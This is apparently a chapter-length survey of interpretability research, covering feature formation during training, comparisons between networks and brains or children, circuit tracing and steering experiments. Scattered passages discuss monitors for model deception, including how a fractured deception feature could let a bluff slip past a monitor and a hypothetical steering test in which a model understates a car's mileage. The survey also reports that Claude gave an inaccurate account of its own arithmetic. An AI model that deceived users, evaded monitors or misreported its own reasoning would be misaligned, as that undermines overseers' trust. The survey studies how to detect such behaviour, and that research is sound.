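More complex features tended to come later. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model repeat a sequence, appeared mostly after step 10,000. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction feature is active on the next "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. Earlier research suggests that induction relies on information about previous tokens, which would explain the order. The trend was weaker across a random sample of 100 features. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the features' complexity from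 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when the features peaked. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports thresholds in training time and model size at which features for particular subjects appear.

Around step 1,000, most features turned so far that their old and new directions were nearly at right angles. Ge and colleagues still count each as one feature because it is active on the same tokens before and after. This convention is reasonable, but it means that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that changes direction from one that disappears while another starts responding to the same inputs. A crosscoder also gives each feature a single activation per token for the whole of training, so it would probably divide the history of Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron, which responded to different inputs at different stages of training,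 among several features.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when features start to affect what a model does. They used three language models with about a billion weights each and tested whether the models chose verbs that agreed with their subjects. For each feature, they estimated how much the preference for the right verb would fall without it, and then worked out each checkpoint's share of the total effect. These are three features from Pythia:

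| Feature | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, features for grammatical categories generally replaced detectors for particular words and word fragments. Pythia's accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but its features continued to change. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features worked in only one language, and later ones covered several. One feature responded to words for "boss" in five languages. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those it shared concerned punctuation and brackets.

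A feature's training history can help check its label. If a feature labelled "plural noun" was most important early in training, it may only detect a few common endings. But Bayazit and colleagues warn that such features are easy to mistake for stable, humanlike concepts. They also estimated the features' effects from gradients, a quick approximation to removing each feature in turn.

A crosscoder could help users of a deception monitor find out whether the monitor's feature formed while the model was learning to predict novels or during later training on tasks. On a functional theory of meaning, the feature's origin could affect what it represents.

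### Features that exist before any learning

The features that Ge and colleagues found at step 0 can't have been learned. They are consistent with the earlier finding that autoencoders produce plausible labels for networks with random weights. These features decay gradually, which suggests that training replaces many of them.

Around 2020, some researchers reported units in untrained image networks that responded selectively to faces, and others reported units that responded selectively to the number of objects in a picture. These results seemed to suggest that a network's design could give it the beginnings of a concept before any training, much as some psychologists think newborn babies already have a sense of number.

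The evidence for number units was weaker than it looked. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that 12.8% of the units in one layer of an untrained network passed the usual test for number selectivity, compared with 9.6% after the network had learned to recognise objects. The selected units in the untrained network had response curves like those of number neurons in monkeys, but only when the researchers used too few test pictures. Some units will then respond most to, say, five dots by chance, and if researchers select those units and average their responses, the curve will peak at five.

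Models can also score as similar without any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the shared design of transformers and concludes that training drives models apart. That may be partly true, but the models also process the same text, and CKA can be high for unrelated networks. Still, the result shows that we can't attribute all the similarity between trained models to what they have learned.

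### When a vision network starts to resemble the brain

Most studies that compare networks with brains use existing models, which differ in many ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained versions of one network, DINOv3, that differed in size, amount of training and type of training image. DINOv3 learns from images without labels naming the objects in them.

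One study compared a neural network's activity with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. For each small part of the brain, it found the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicted that part's response, then tested the prediction on other photographs. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and was about 0.45 in the best-predicted part of the brain. The correlation reached half its final value after 2% of training.

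Increasing the network's size from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the score only slightly, from 0.096 to 0.107. The gains were larger in areas towards the front of the brain than in the first visual areas.

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same size on 10 million images each: one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more as they trained, so some of the similarity must come from properties that very different images share. But the network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, even in the first visual area. This is some of the best evidence about how features originate because the researchers varied the type of image while keeping network size and amount of training the same.

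The network first came to match brain areas that handle simple visual information, and matched the prefrontal cortex last. Across the areas studied, the time taken to reach half of the final score correlated with distance from the first visual area (0.91) and with how much an area expands between infancy and adulthood (0.88). Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may follow some of the same stages as brain development.

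The suggestion is interesting but goes well beyond the data, because all the scans were of adults. Areas far from the first visual area tend both to expand more and to mature later, so the two correlations probably reflect a single trend. A simpler explanation is that complex features depend on simple ones, so almost any system that learns in layers might acquire them in this order. Raugel and colleagues recommend comparing the network with scans of infants and children, which would be a better test.

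### Do models learn words in the same order as children?

Researchers know much more about how children learn words than about how their visual concepts develop, because many parents have filled in checklists of the words their children say. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) compares these records with word learning in small language models trained from scratch for the study, including one set trained only on speech to children. For each of 305 words, the paper identifies the age in months by which at least half the children had said it, and uses nine measures to estimate when a model had learned it. One measure was the probability the model gave the word in places where it actually occurred.

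No measure put the words in an order close to the children's, and the correlations never exceeded 0.31 in either direction. Children tended to learn words for concrete things early, while the models did better with abstract words. In the models with the most training text, word frequency alone explained 61% of the variation on the measure just described, compared with less than 1% for the children.

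A more recent study, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), gives models a better chance by using ones trained on the language around individual children, but reaches much the same conclusion. These models helped slightly in predicting which words a child could say, but word frequency alone did slightly better. The order in which the models learned words didn't improve predictions of when children learn them once the researchers had accounted for frequency, concreteness and word class.

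Children also speed up in a way that models don't. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to

t^κ

where t is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. If κ is 1, each new experience of language counts as much as the last. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 1% chance of saying "spoon" at 15 months. With κ at 1, the chance at 30 months would be about 2%, but with κ at 10.6 it would be about 94%. For language models trained on 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1.

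Frank's explanation is that children's memory and processing speed improve, and that they use the words they know to work out new ones. His data come from parents' reports of what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from learning to speak rather than learning what words mean. Even so, the gap is very large. By DiFrisco and Jaeger's criterion of dynamics, children and these models learn words by different processes, though their words could still end up referring to the same things.

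Results for grammar looked more encouraging at first. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 small language models and tested them on simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. Children master these in that order, and so did 46 of the models. But the models seemed to use a shortcut on the hardest test. They did well when the verb agreed with the nearest noun, as in "the cat of the lady is hungry", but no better than chance otherwise. The order also runs from simple to complex, so we would expect it from many kinds of learner. It would have been more impressive if the models had matched the order in which children learn concrete and abstract words, such as "spoon" and "idea", because predicting text does not require learning concrete words first.

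### Two explanations of convergence

Shen and colleagues compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The language models received captions instead of the photographs. Models that did better on standard tests matched the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The researchers see the similarity between models and brains as a form of convergent evolution, and argue that certain solutions may be universal for intelligent systems, whatever they are made of.

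Shen and colleagues also followed several models through training and found that similarity to the brain increased before performance did. In the language models, this similarity began to rise after about 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%, when scores on two language tests were only about halfway to their final values. They suggest that brainlike representations may be a necessary step towards high performance.

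The timing doesn't show that the step is necessary. A model may have to learn many things before it can answer test questions, and some of those could make it more similar to the brain without being essential. In the middle layers of the language models, similarity also declined somewhat after the first 10% of training, although performance kept improving. The correlation of 0.89 should also be treated with caution, because Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, which tends to be higher for wider models.

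Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, that a system's representations depend on its senses, goals, resources and experience, and that two systems are alike to the extent that these constraints overlap. In biology, an animal's umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers, which people can't see.

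Both explanations allow for convergence, since biologists also explain convergent evolution by shared demands. The explanations differ in how much convergence they predict. Under the Platonic hypothesis, there is one best way to represent the world, so the remaining differences between systems are errors that should shrink as models improve. Bosch and colleagues predict that many differences will be systematic and persist. They cite image classifiers that rely on texture where people rely on shape, and animals that live in the same places but perceive them differently.

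Bosch and colleagues also point out that researchers have mostly compared people with models trained on material that people produced. People took the photographs, chose what to photograph and named the categories, so a vision network's history is less independent of us than it seems. If every model in a study has learned from human material, the study can't show that all intelligent systems would converge. Bosch and colleagues recommend training models on data that people have shaped much less, such as smells or the echoes that bats use to find their way.

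The experiment with satellite and cell images is a small step in this direction, and its results fit the view of Bosch and colleagues slightly better. Similarity to the brain fell, but didn't disappear, when the images were unlike anything people normally see. A defender of universal representations could reply that the networks were small and were trained on only 10 million images each.

A weakness of the Umwelt hypothesis is that almost anything can count as a constraint, from a system's energy supply to its culture, so researchers could explain any similarity between two systems after the fact by finding a constraint they share. The hypothesis becomes testable only if researchers say in advance which constraints matter for which representations. For deception, they might predict that a model trained on human writing would group lies with betrayal and fraud, as people do, but would lack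 whatever people learn from the fear of being caught.

### Different routes to the same feature

Even a complete history of how a feature formed in training wouldn't settle whether it matches a human concept. The same body part can develop by different routes, as the vertebrate gut does. People also acquire concepts in different ways. One child may learn about whales on a boat trip and another from a picture book, and they can still talk to each other about whales.

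*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that in every language model studied, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The patterns survived when the researchers replaced each number in the training text with a random one but kept each number's overall frequency the same, so the frequencies alone were enough to produce them. These frequencies presumably reflect people's habits of counting in tens and favoring round numbers.

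The patterns didn't always make a number's last digit easy to read, and two networks trained on the same text could learn different things. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text, then fitted probes for the last digit to each. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the transformer scored 85 and the LSTM scored about 0, although the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger.

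Models with very different training also ended up with similar readable features of this kind. Some learned them from ordinary text, where numbers appear alongside words and other numbers. Others learned them from training on addition problems with numbers long enough to take up several tokens.

A child may first learn about deception by hiding a biscuit, while a language model may learn about it from spy novels. That difference is a good reason to check whether their concepts of deception work differently, but it doesn't show that they do.

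## Evidence from how a feature is connected

Two features can respond to the same inputs even though a network computes them from different things and uses them for different purposes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that detects fur and another that detects dogs' bodies. Both would be active on most photographs of dogs, so their activity might not tell them apart. Their connections would distinguish them, because the dog neuron should get input from neurons for things like legs and snouts, which the fur neuron doesn't need.

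Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Separate groups of neurons detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. A later layer combines the two, so its neurons respond to heads facing either way. A neuron for a head with a neck gets its input about the head only from the side where the head should be. This wiring would not help detect fur, so it is evidence that the feature means "dog" and not "dog-like texture", although a realistic stuffed toy would still activate it.

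### Tracing a circuit

Researchers trace a feature's circuit by looking for the earlier features that drive it and the later features it drives. In a vision network, they can read much of this from the weights. For example, many of the pictures that most strongly activated one InceptionV1 neuron showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those pictures might have labelled it "clock". *Curve Detectors* describes a way to check. For each picture, the researchers multiplied the activity of every neuron in the previous layer by the weight of its connection to this neuron, then generated an image of what the products represented. These images showed curves, so the clocks had activated the neuron because they were round.

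Language models are harder to trace, partly because attention moves information between words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained 30 million features, much like a sparse autoencoder's, to stand in for its MLP neurons. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added correction terms for whatever the features missed. With those fixed, the contribution of feature s to feature t is

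contribution = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activity of s and w_st is the strength of its link to t. Consider a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. With made-up numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its link to a feature for saying "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. If features for "capital" contribute 1.5 and "Dallas" contributes 0.5 directly, "Texas" provides half of the total. The researchers repeat the calculation back to the words of the prompt, drop the weakest links and group related features by hand.

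The real diagram for this prompt led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", but it also included a shortcut that skipped Texas. Since the diagram describes the substitute features, Lindsey and colleagues had to check it on the original model. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also took the attention patterns as given in their diagrams, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains in detail. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns.

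### Curve detectors

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves in a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four are based on the neurons' activity, such as their responses to drawn curves and rotated photographs, and three are based on their connections.

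The wiring from earlier neurons looks like a procedure for finding curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early curve neuron to a later one, with one weight for each relative position. The positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence of short curves at each point along a longer one. Early neurons that detect curves bending the opposite way connect with negative weights at the same points. In later neurons that prefer a different orientation, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

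The neurons that receive input from curve neurons detect circles, spirals and rounded surfaces, as we would expect if curve neurons detect curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, following the procedure they had found in the original. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the learned neurons did. This is a demanding test, because a misreading of the weights would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. The original circuit has many small weights that nobody has explained, but they don't seem to be essential.

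The curve detector's label is among the best supported of any feature's, but the evidence from its connections is only about the network. Animals' brains are also thought to have cells that detect curves. Researchers identified those cells by what they respond to, so no one has yet compared their circuits with the network's.

### From a network to a mouse

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how finely it repeats. A bird's feathers have a high spatial frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in InceptionV1 that respond when a fine pattern on one side meets a coarse one on the other. These neurons surprised researchers, unlike curve detectors, which they had expected to find.

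The detectors get most of their input from two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns. The fine group excites a detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse group does the opposite. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help to find boundaries, and such neurons often respond the same way whichever side is fine. Three other networks have detectors built from the same two parts. This is better evidence of convergence than similar activity would be, because the networks also compute the feature in the same way.

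In 2020, Olah and colleagues mentioned that some neuroscientists thought animals might have high-low frequency detectors too. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report something similar in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process most visual information. They then trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that were as different as possible but that it predicted would all activate the neuron strongly, and showed them to the same mice. On average, these images produced 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, close to the predicted 85%.

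Many of the neurons responded to a fixed pattern on one side of their part of the visual field and to any patch of a particular texture on the other. Images with this structure produced 86% of the response that freely generated images did, while images with texture on both sides produced only 31%. About 77% of the neurons studied preferred finer patterns on the textured side than on the fixed side. Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes. According to the predictive network, 99.1% of the neurons preferred an image containing a boundary, most often one where the stripes differed in spatial frequency.

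The mouse neurons respond much like the high-low frequency detectors, but they are also selective for a specific pattern on one side. The stripe test is weaker evidence than the recordings because it used predicted responses.

Ding and colleagues also looked at wiring, using data from the MICrONS project, which recorded the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then reconstructed their connections with an electron microscope. They studied 19 neurons that send signals to 570 others. The receiving neurons tended to respond to more varied images than the sending ones, as we would expect if the brain builds flexible detectors from simpler ones. But the researchers haven't yet tested whether a two-part neuron gets input from separate "fine" and "coarse" groups, as the artificial detectors do. More complete reconstructions should make that test possible, and it would be the first real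 comparison between the wiring of this feature in a network and in an animal.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59, and found two main paths that work at the same time. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92, which gives a rough estimate. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, which gives the last digit. Together, the paths make 95 the most likely answer. This method differs from the one children learn at school.

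When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found the same two paths in this longer conversation. They think the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, but learned to add through a separate process. Its answer and explanation were both humanlike, so the researchers could tell that it added differently from a person only by examining how its features were connected.

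The two methods have something in common, since many people have also memorised the sums of single digits. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also more general than a memorised answer. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when the next one would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model used the feature to predict the final 5. It would have been hard to guess from the citation alone that the feature had anything to do with addition.

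It therefore seems fair to say that this circuit represents addition, even though it works differently from the school method. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register and a shopkeeper both compute sums, but the register may use binary and the shopkeeper decimal. Claude and a schoolchild also compute the same thing by different procedures.

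### Two algorithms with the same circle

Networks can also differ from one another in how they use a feature. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small transformers that learned modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks arranged the numbers in circles, but didn't all use the circles in the same way.

Some networks used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their sum is 240 degrees, the position of 8.

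Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. If their angles are α and β, the halfway point is

cos((α − β)/2) × [cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)]

The part in square brackets gives a direction midway between the numbers. For 3 and 5, it points towards 4. For 9 and 11, which also add up to 8 on a clock, it points towards 10. Since 4 and 10 are at opposite ends of one line through the centre, the network can identify the sum from the line. But 1 and 7 also add up to 8, and they are directly opposite each other, so the first cosine is zero and the halfway point is the centre, which lies on every such line. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

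The networks' design, such as how freely attention could vary, affected which algorithm they learned, and some networks combined more than one. A researcher who examined only the starting vectors would have found circles whichever algorithm a network used, and might have concluded that the networks all added in the same way.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues think such differences may be a widespread flaw in how networks learn. They suspect that ordinary training often produces "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if a network has several separate mechanisms for something that one mechanism could do, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For instance, a network's concept of counting would be fractured if the network counted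 bricks and apples separately, and entangled if the kind of object affected the count.

The main experiment by Kumar and colleagues uses networks that each draw a single picture. The input is a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and the output is the pixel's colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would be the parents of the next generation. The researchers gave a second network of the same design random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

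Because the input is only a position, each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, they are an irregular patchwork, and the two halves match only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, but in the copy it nearly always distorted the skull in ways that made no sense.

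Simpler networks had already shown that the same function can have very different internal representations. The skull example also shows that this difference can affect what happens when someone changes the network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything we normally observe and still respond differently to interventions.

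Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the copy has well-organised features along directions that combine several neurons. They looked for such directions with a standard statistical method, and they also changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still changed incoherently, while the Picbreeder skull changed in meaningful ways.

It is less clear whether the result applies to large models. A network that draws one skull gains nothing from learning that skulls are symmetrical, but a language model can use the same arithmetic in millions of texts. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation, but warn that it might only hide the fractures. Their evidence includes GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but we can't tell from the improvement alone whether it had one mechanism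 for counting or several good ones.

They also cite Claude's addition as an example of a network relying on rough rules. The estimate does rely on them, but the same circuit is also evidence of a unified concept, because the model reuses a single feature for sums, tables and citations. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between English, French and Chinese than a smaller model did. Large models may well have fractured concepts in some areas and unified ones in others, so researchers need to check each concept separately.

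The skull experiment also has a confound that matters for comparisons with people. Picbreeder users chose the parents of every generation, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical and had faces long before they looked like skulls. The Picbreeder network may have humanlike parts because people, in effect, selected for them. Kumar and colleagues think the order in which the network acquired its structure mattered, and point to earlier work in which the same evolutionary method produced much more bloated networks when given a fixed picture to copy.

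If a model's concept of deception is fractured, one feature might be active when the model lies about test results and a different one when it bluffs in a negotiation. A monitor that uses only the first feature would miss the bluff, even if that feature is labeled correctly and has never raised a false alarm.

### Human concepts have no wiring diagram

Nobody knows how a human concept works in the brain, so we can't compare its wiring with a feature's. Anthropic notes that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Even a complete map of the brain's connections might not be enough. Scientists have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but according to He and colleagues, the map by itself didn't explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

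One substitute is to compare behaviour that depends on the procedure. People usually take longer over sums that involve carrying, which is evidence that they really carry. We can't time Claude in the same way, but we could compare mistakes. A person who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 will answer 85. A system that combines a bad estimate with the right last digit could also answer 85, but it should be about as likely to answer 105. Comparing many such mistakes would help us tell which procedure a system uses without looking inside it.

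Another substitute is connections that people have written down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and other symptoms, and asked which other symptom to check for. The features for her symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never named it. Those features in turn activated features for vision problems, which the model suggested asking about. A medical textbook contains the same links. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness instead. This is good evidence that the features play part of the causal role of a doctor's concept, but it doesn't show whether a doctor's brain gets from one idea to the next in a similar way.

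To study deception, He and colleagues suggest asking how a model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine its output. A feature for strategic deception should get input from features that represent what is true and what the listener believes, and it should affect which statement the model outputs. If it gets most of its input from words like "spy" and "secret", the label "strategic deception" is probably wrong.

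Such checks will be easier if researchers can read a model's connections directly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied small language models, including two whose training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. They removed one remaining weight at a time and had a language model describe where in a text the predictions changed. For one weight, the affected words included "called" and "shouted".

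They scored each description by putting the weight back in only some places:

score = min(R, 1 − I)

R is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only where the description applies, and I is the share that disappears when it is restored everywhere else. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.8. To pass, a description had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text. About 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in the two sparse models had descriptions that passed reliably on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models therefore have no reliable description. The method also explains only when a weight matters, which is just part of explaining what it does.

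## Evidence from perturbing features and inputs

A feature can have sensible connections and still have little effect on what a model does, so researchers also run experiments. They can change the feature, much as geneticists disable a gene, and see how the model's behavior changes, or they can alter the input and see which changes don't affect the network.

### Steering, ablation and the Golden Gate Bridge

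Let h be a layer's activity at one token, v a feature's direction and f the feature's current activity. Setting the feature's activity to a chosen value c changes h to

h′ = h + (c − f)v

Ablation sets c to 0. Steering sets c above f to strengthen the feature, or below f to suppress it. In the "dogs jump" example, h is [2.6, 1.5], the "dogs" direction is [2.0, −0.3] and f is 1, so setting c to 4 gives [8.6, 0.6]. Many researchers use directions that don't come from an autoencoder, such as the average activity on texts with some property minus the average on texts without it. With such a direction v, they steer by adding a multiple of v to h, and ablate by removing the part of h that lies along v.

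The best-known example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to references in several languages and to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Golden Gate Claude*, also describes how the model's answers came to focus on the bridge.

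This was good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge, since the researchers had chosen the label from its inputs and the outputs then matched. But the effect was unlike that of a human concept, because people who think hard about a bridge don't come to believe they are one. The feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the range the network learned to handle, and the rest of the network shaped the response, as the fly's tissue shaped the effect of the mouse gene.

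### Why mentioning a bridge is weak evidence

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activity and a vector for that word. If we add a vector v, multiplied by α, to the final activity, the score of a word with vector u rises by α(v · u). The odds of one word against another are then multiplied by the exponential of the difference between their score changes. For example, if v · u is 1 higher for "bridge" than for "river", an α of 3 multiplies the odds of "bridge" against "river" by about 20. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same kind of exponential change for a simplified model.

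A researcher could build a direction from the vectors for "bridge", "fog" and "San Francisco", and steering with it would make the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction would pass the usual test even if the model never used it to represent the bridge. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) includes a similar comparison that steers with the difference between two words' starting vectors. This produced the target word, but the surrounding text was confused or still partly about the original word.

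In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the features that detect certain words in the input are rarely the ones that promote those words in the output. Detectors are mostly in early layers and promoters in late ones. Moderate steering with one late feature that promoted "hair" produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, and stronger steering produced "hair" over and over. Yet none of the words that most activated this feature were among those it promoted.

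Another feature was strongly active on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly. Since "school" is a natural continuation of "primary", the feature may well represent that the last word was "primary". A researcher who followed the usual standard and counted only the expected word, "primary", would have rejected this fairly accurate label.

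Failed steering isn't good evidence that a concept is missing either. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied models' final word-scoring step to their earlier layers and measured how often it already gave the right answer. Across 24 concepts and five models, the best layer's accuracy correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could raise a target word's probability. Steering worked well for continents but hardly at all for odd and even numbers. Some information was present in a form this step couldn't read. On geography questions in one model, it never got more than 28% right, while a more flexible probe got them all right.

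Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet provides better evidence than the bridge feature. It was active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelt variables and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Increasing its activation made the model predict an error message for correct code. When the researchers set it to a large negative value and gave the model a faulty program for adding 1 and 2, the model predicted the output "3", as if the program had no fault. That answer is hard to explain if the feature only promotes or suppresses words about errors.

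### A stricter test

We could test a direction labelled "deception" by having a model sell used cars through a form where it only decides what mileage to enter. Neither the form nor the answer mentions lying. If the direction represents deception, steering towards it should make the model understate the mileage when this would help the sale, but not when the buyer has already seen the odometer. A direction that just makes the model careless would produce wrong figures in both cases.

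We would also need to test several hundred random directions of equal size, because almost any large push changes the model's output. Testing directions for related concepts, such as secrecy, fiction and honest error, would show whether the effect is specific to deception. We would then repeat the test at many strengths and plot a dose-response curve. An effect that grows steadily while the model still writes sensibly is more convincing than one that appears only when the text becomes incoherent.

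In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran several controls of this kind on a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth instead of agreeing with the user. They point out that two pushes of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so they adjusted the strength of every direction until each changed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount.

None of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the real one, but on average they had 26.5% of its effect. Directions more than 70 degrees away from the real one (a cosine similarity of about 0.3) had 73% of its effect. Reversing the real direction reversed the effect, so the direction clearly mattered. But many quite different directions would have produced much of the same effect, so it is hard to say that this one is *the* direction for truthfulness.

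In another control, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the direction after randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as truthful. Four of the 320 rebuilt directions beat the original, so the original failed the strict threshold the team had set in advance. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so this control was less independent of the original than it seemed.

The simplest and most useful control was to ask questions in which the user was right as well as questions in which the user was wrong. The researchers tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases steering improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three it also lowered the score when the user was right. The direction seemed to make the models contradict the user, whether or not the user was right. The results changed when three people rated the models' free answers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite,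 which had failed with both scoring methods, corrected wrong users 17 percentage points more often with steering and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen, which had passed with one method, showed no reliable improvement. Claims about what a direction does should therefore be tested with more than one measure of the behaviour.

Researchers can also check directly whether a direction just makes certain words more likely. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines directions that make a model choose one software tool over another. Their average cosine similarity to the output vector for the tool's name was about 0.19 in a Gemma model and 0.24 in a Qwen model, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. The paper then splits each direction into the part that points towards the name and the remainder, so that each can be tested alone. *Reasoning-Finetuning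 Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies a direction that makes a model go back and reconsider its reasoning. Making words such as "wait" more likely did not explain the effect, though the direction alone didn't fully explain why the model reconsiders.

### How reliable is steering?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of steering methods, used a less demanding test. It took 500 concepts from the labels of autoencoder features and steered two Gemma 2 models towards each one while they answered ordinary questions. A language model gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, answering the question and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in text, where guessing scores 0.5.

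| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activities | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

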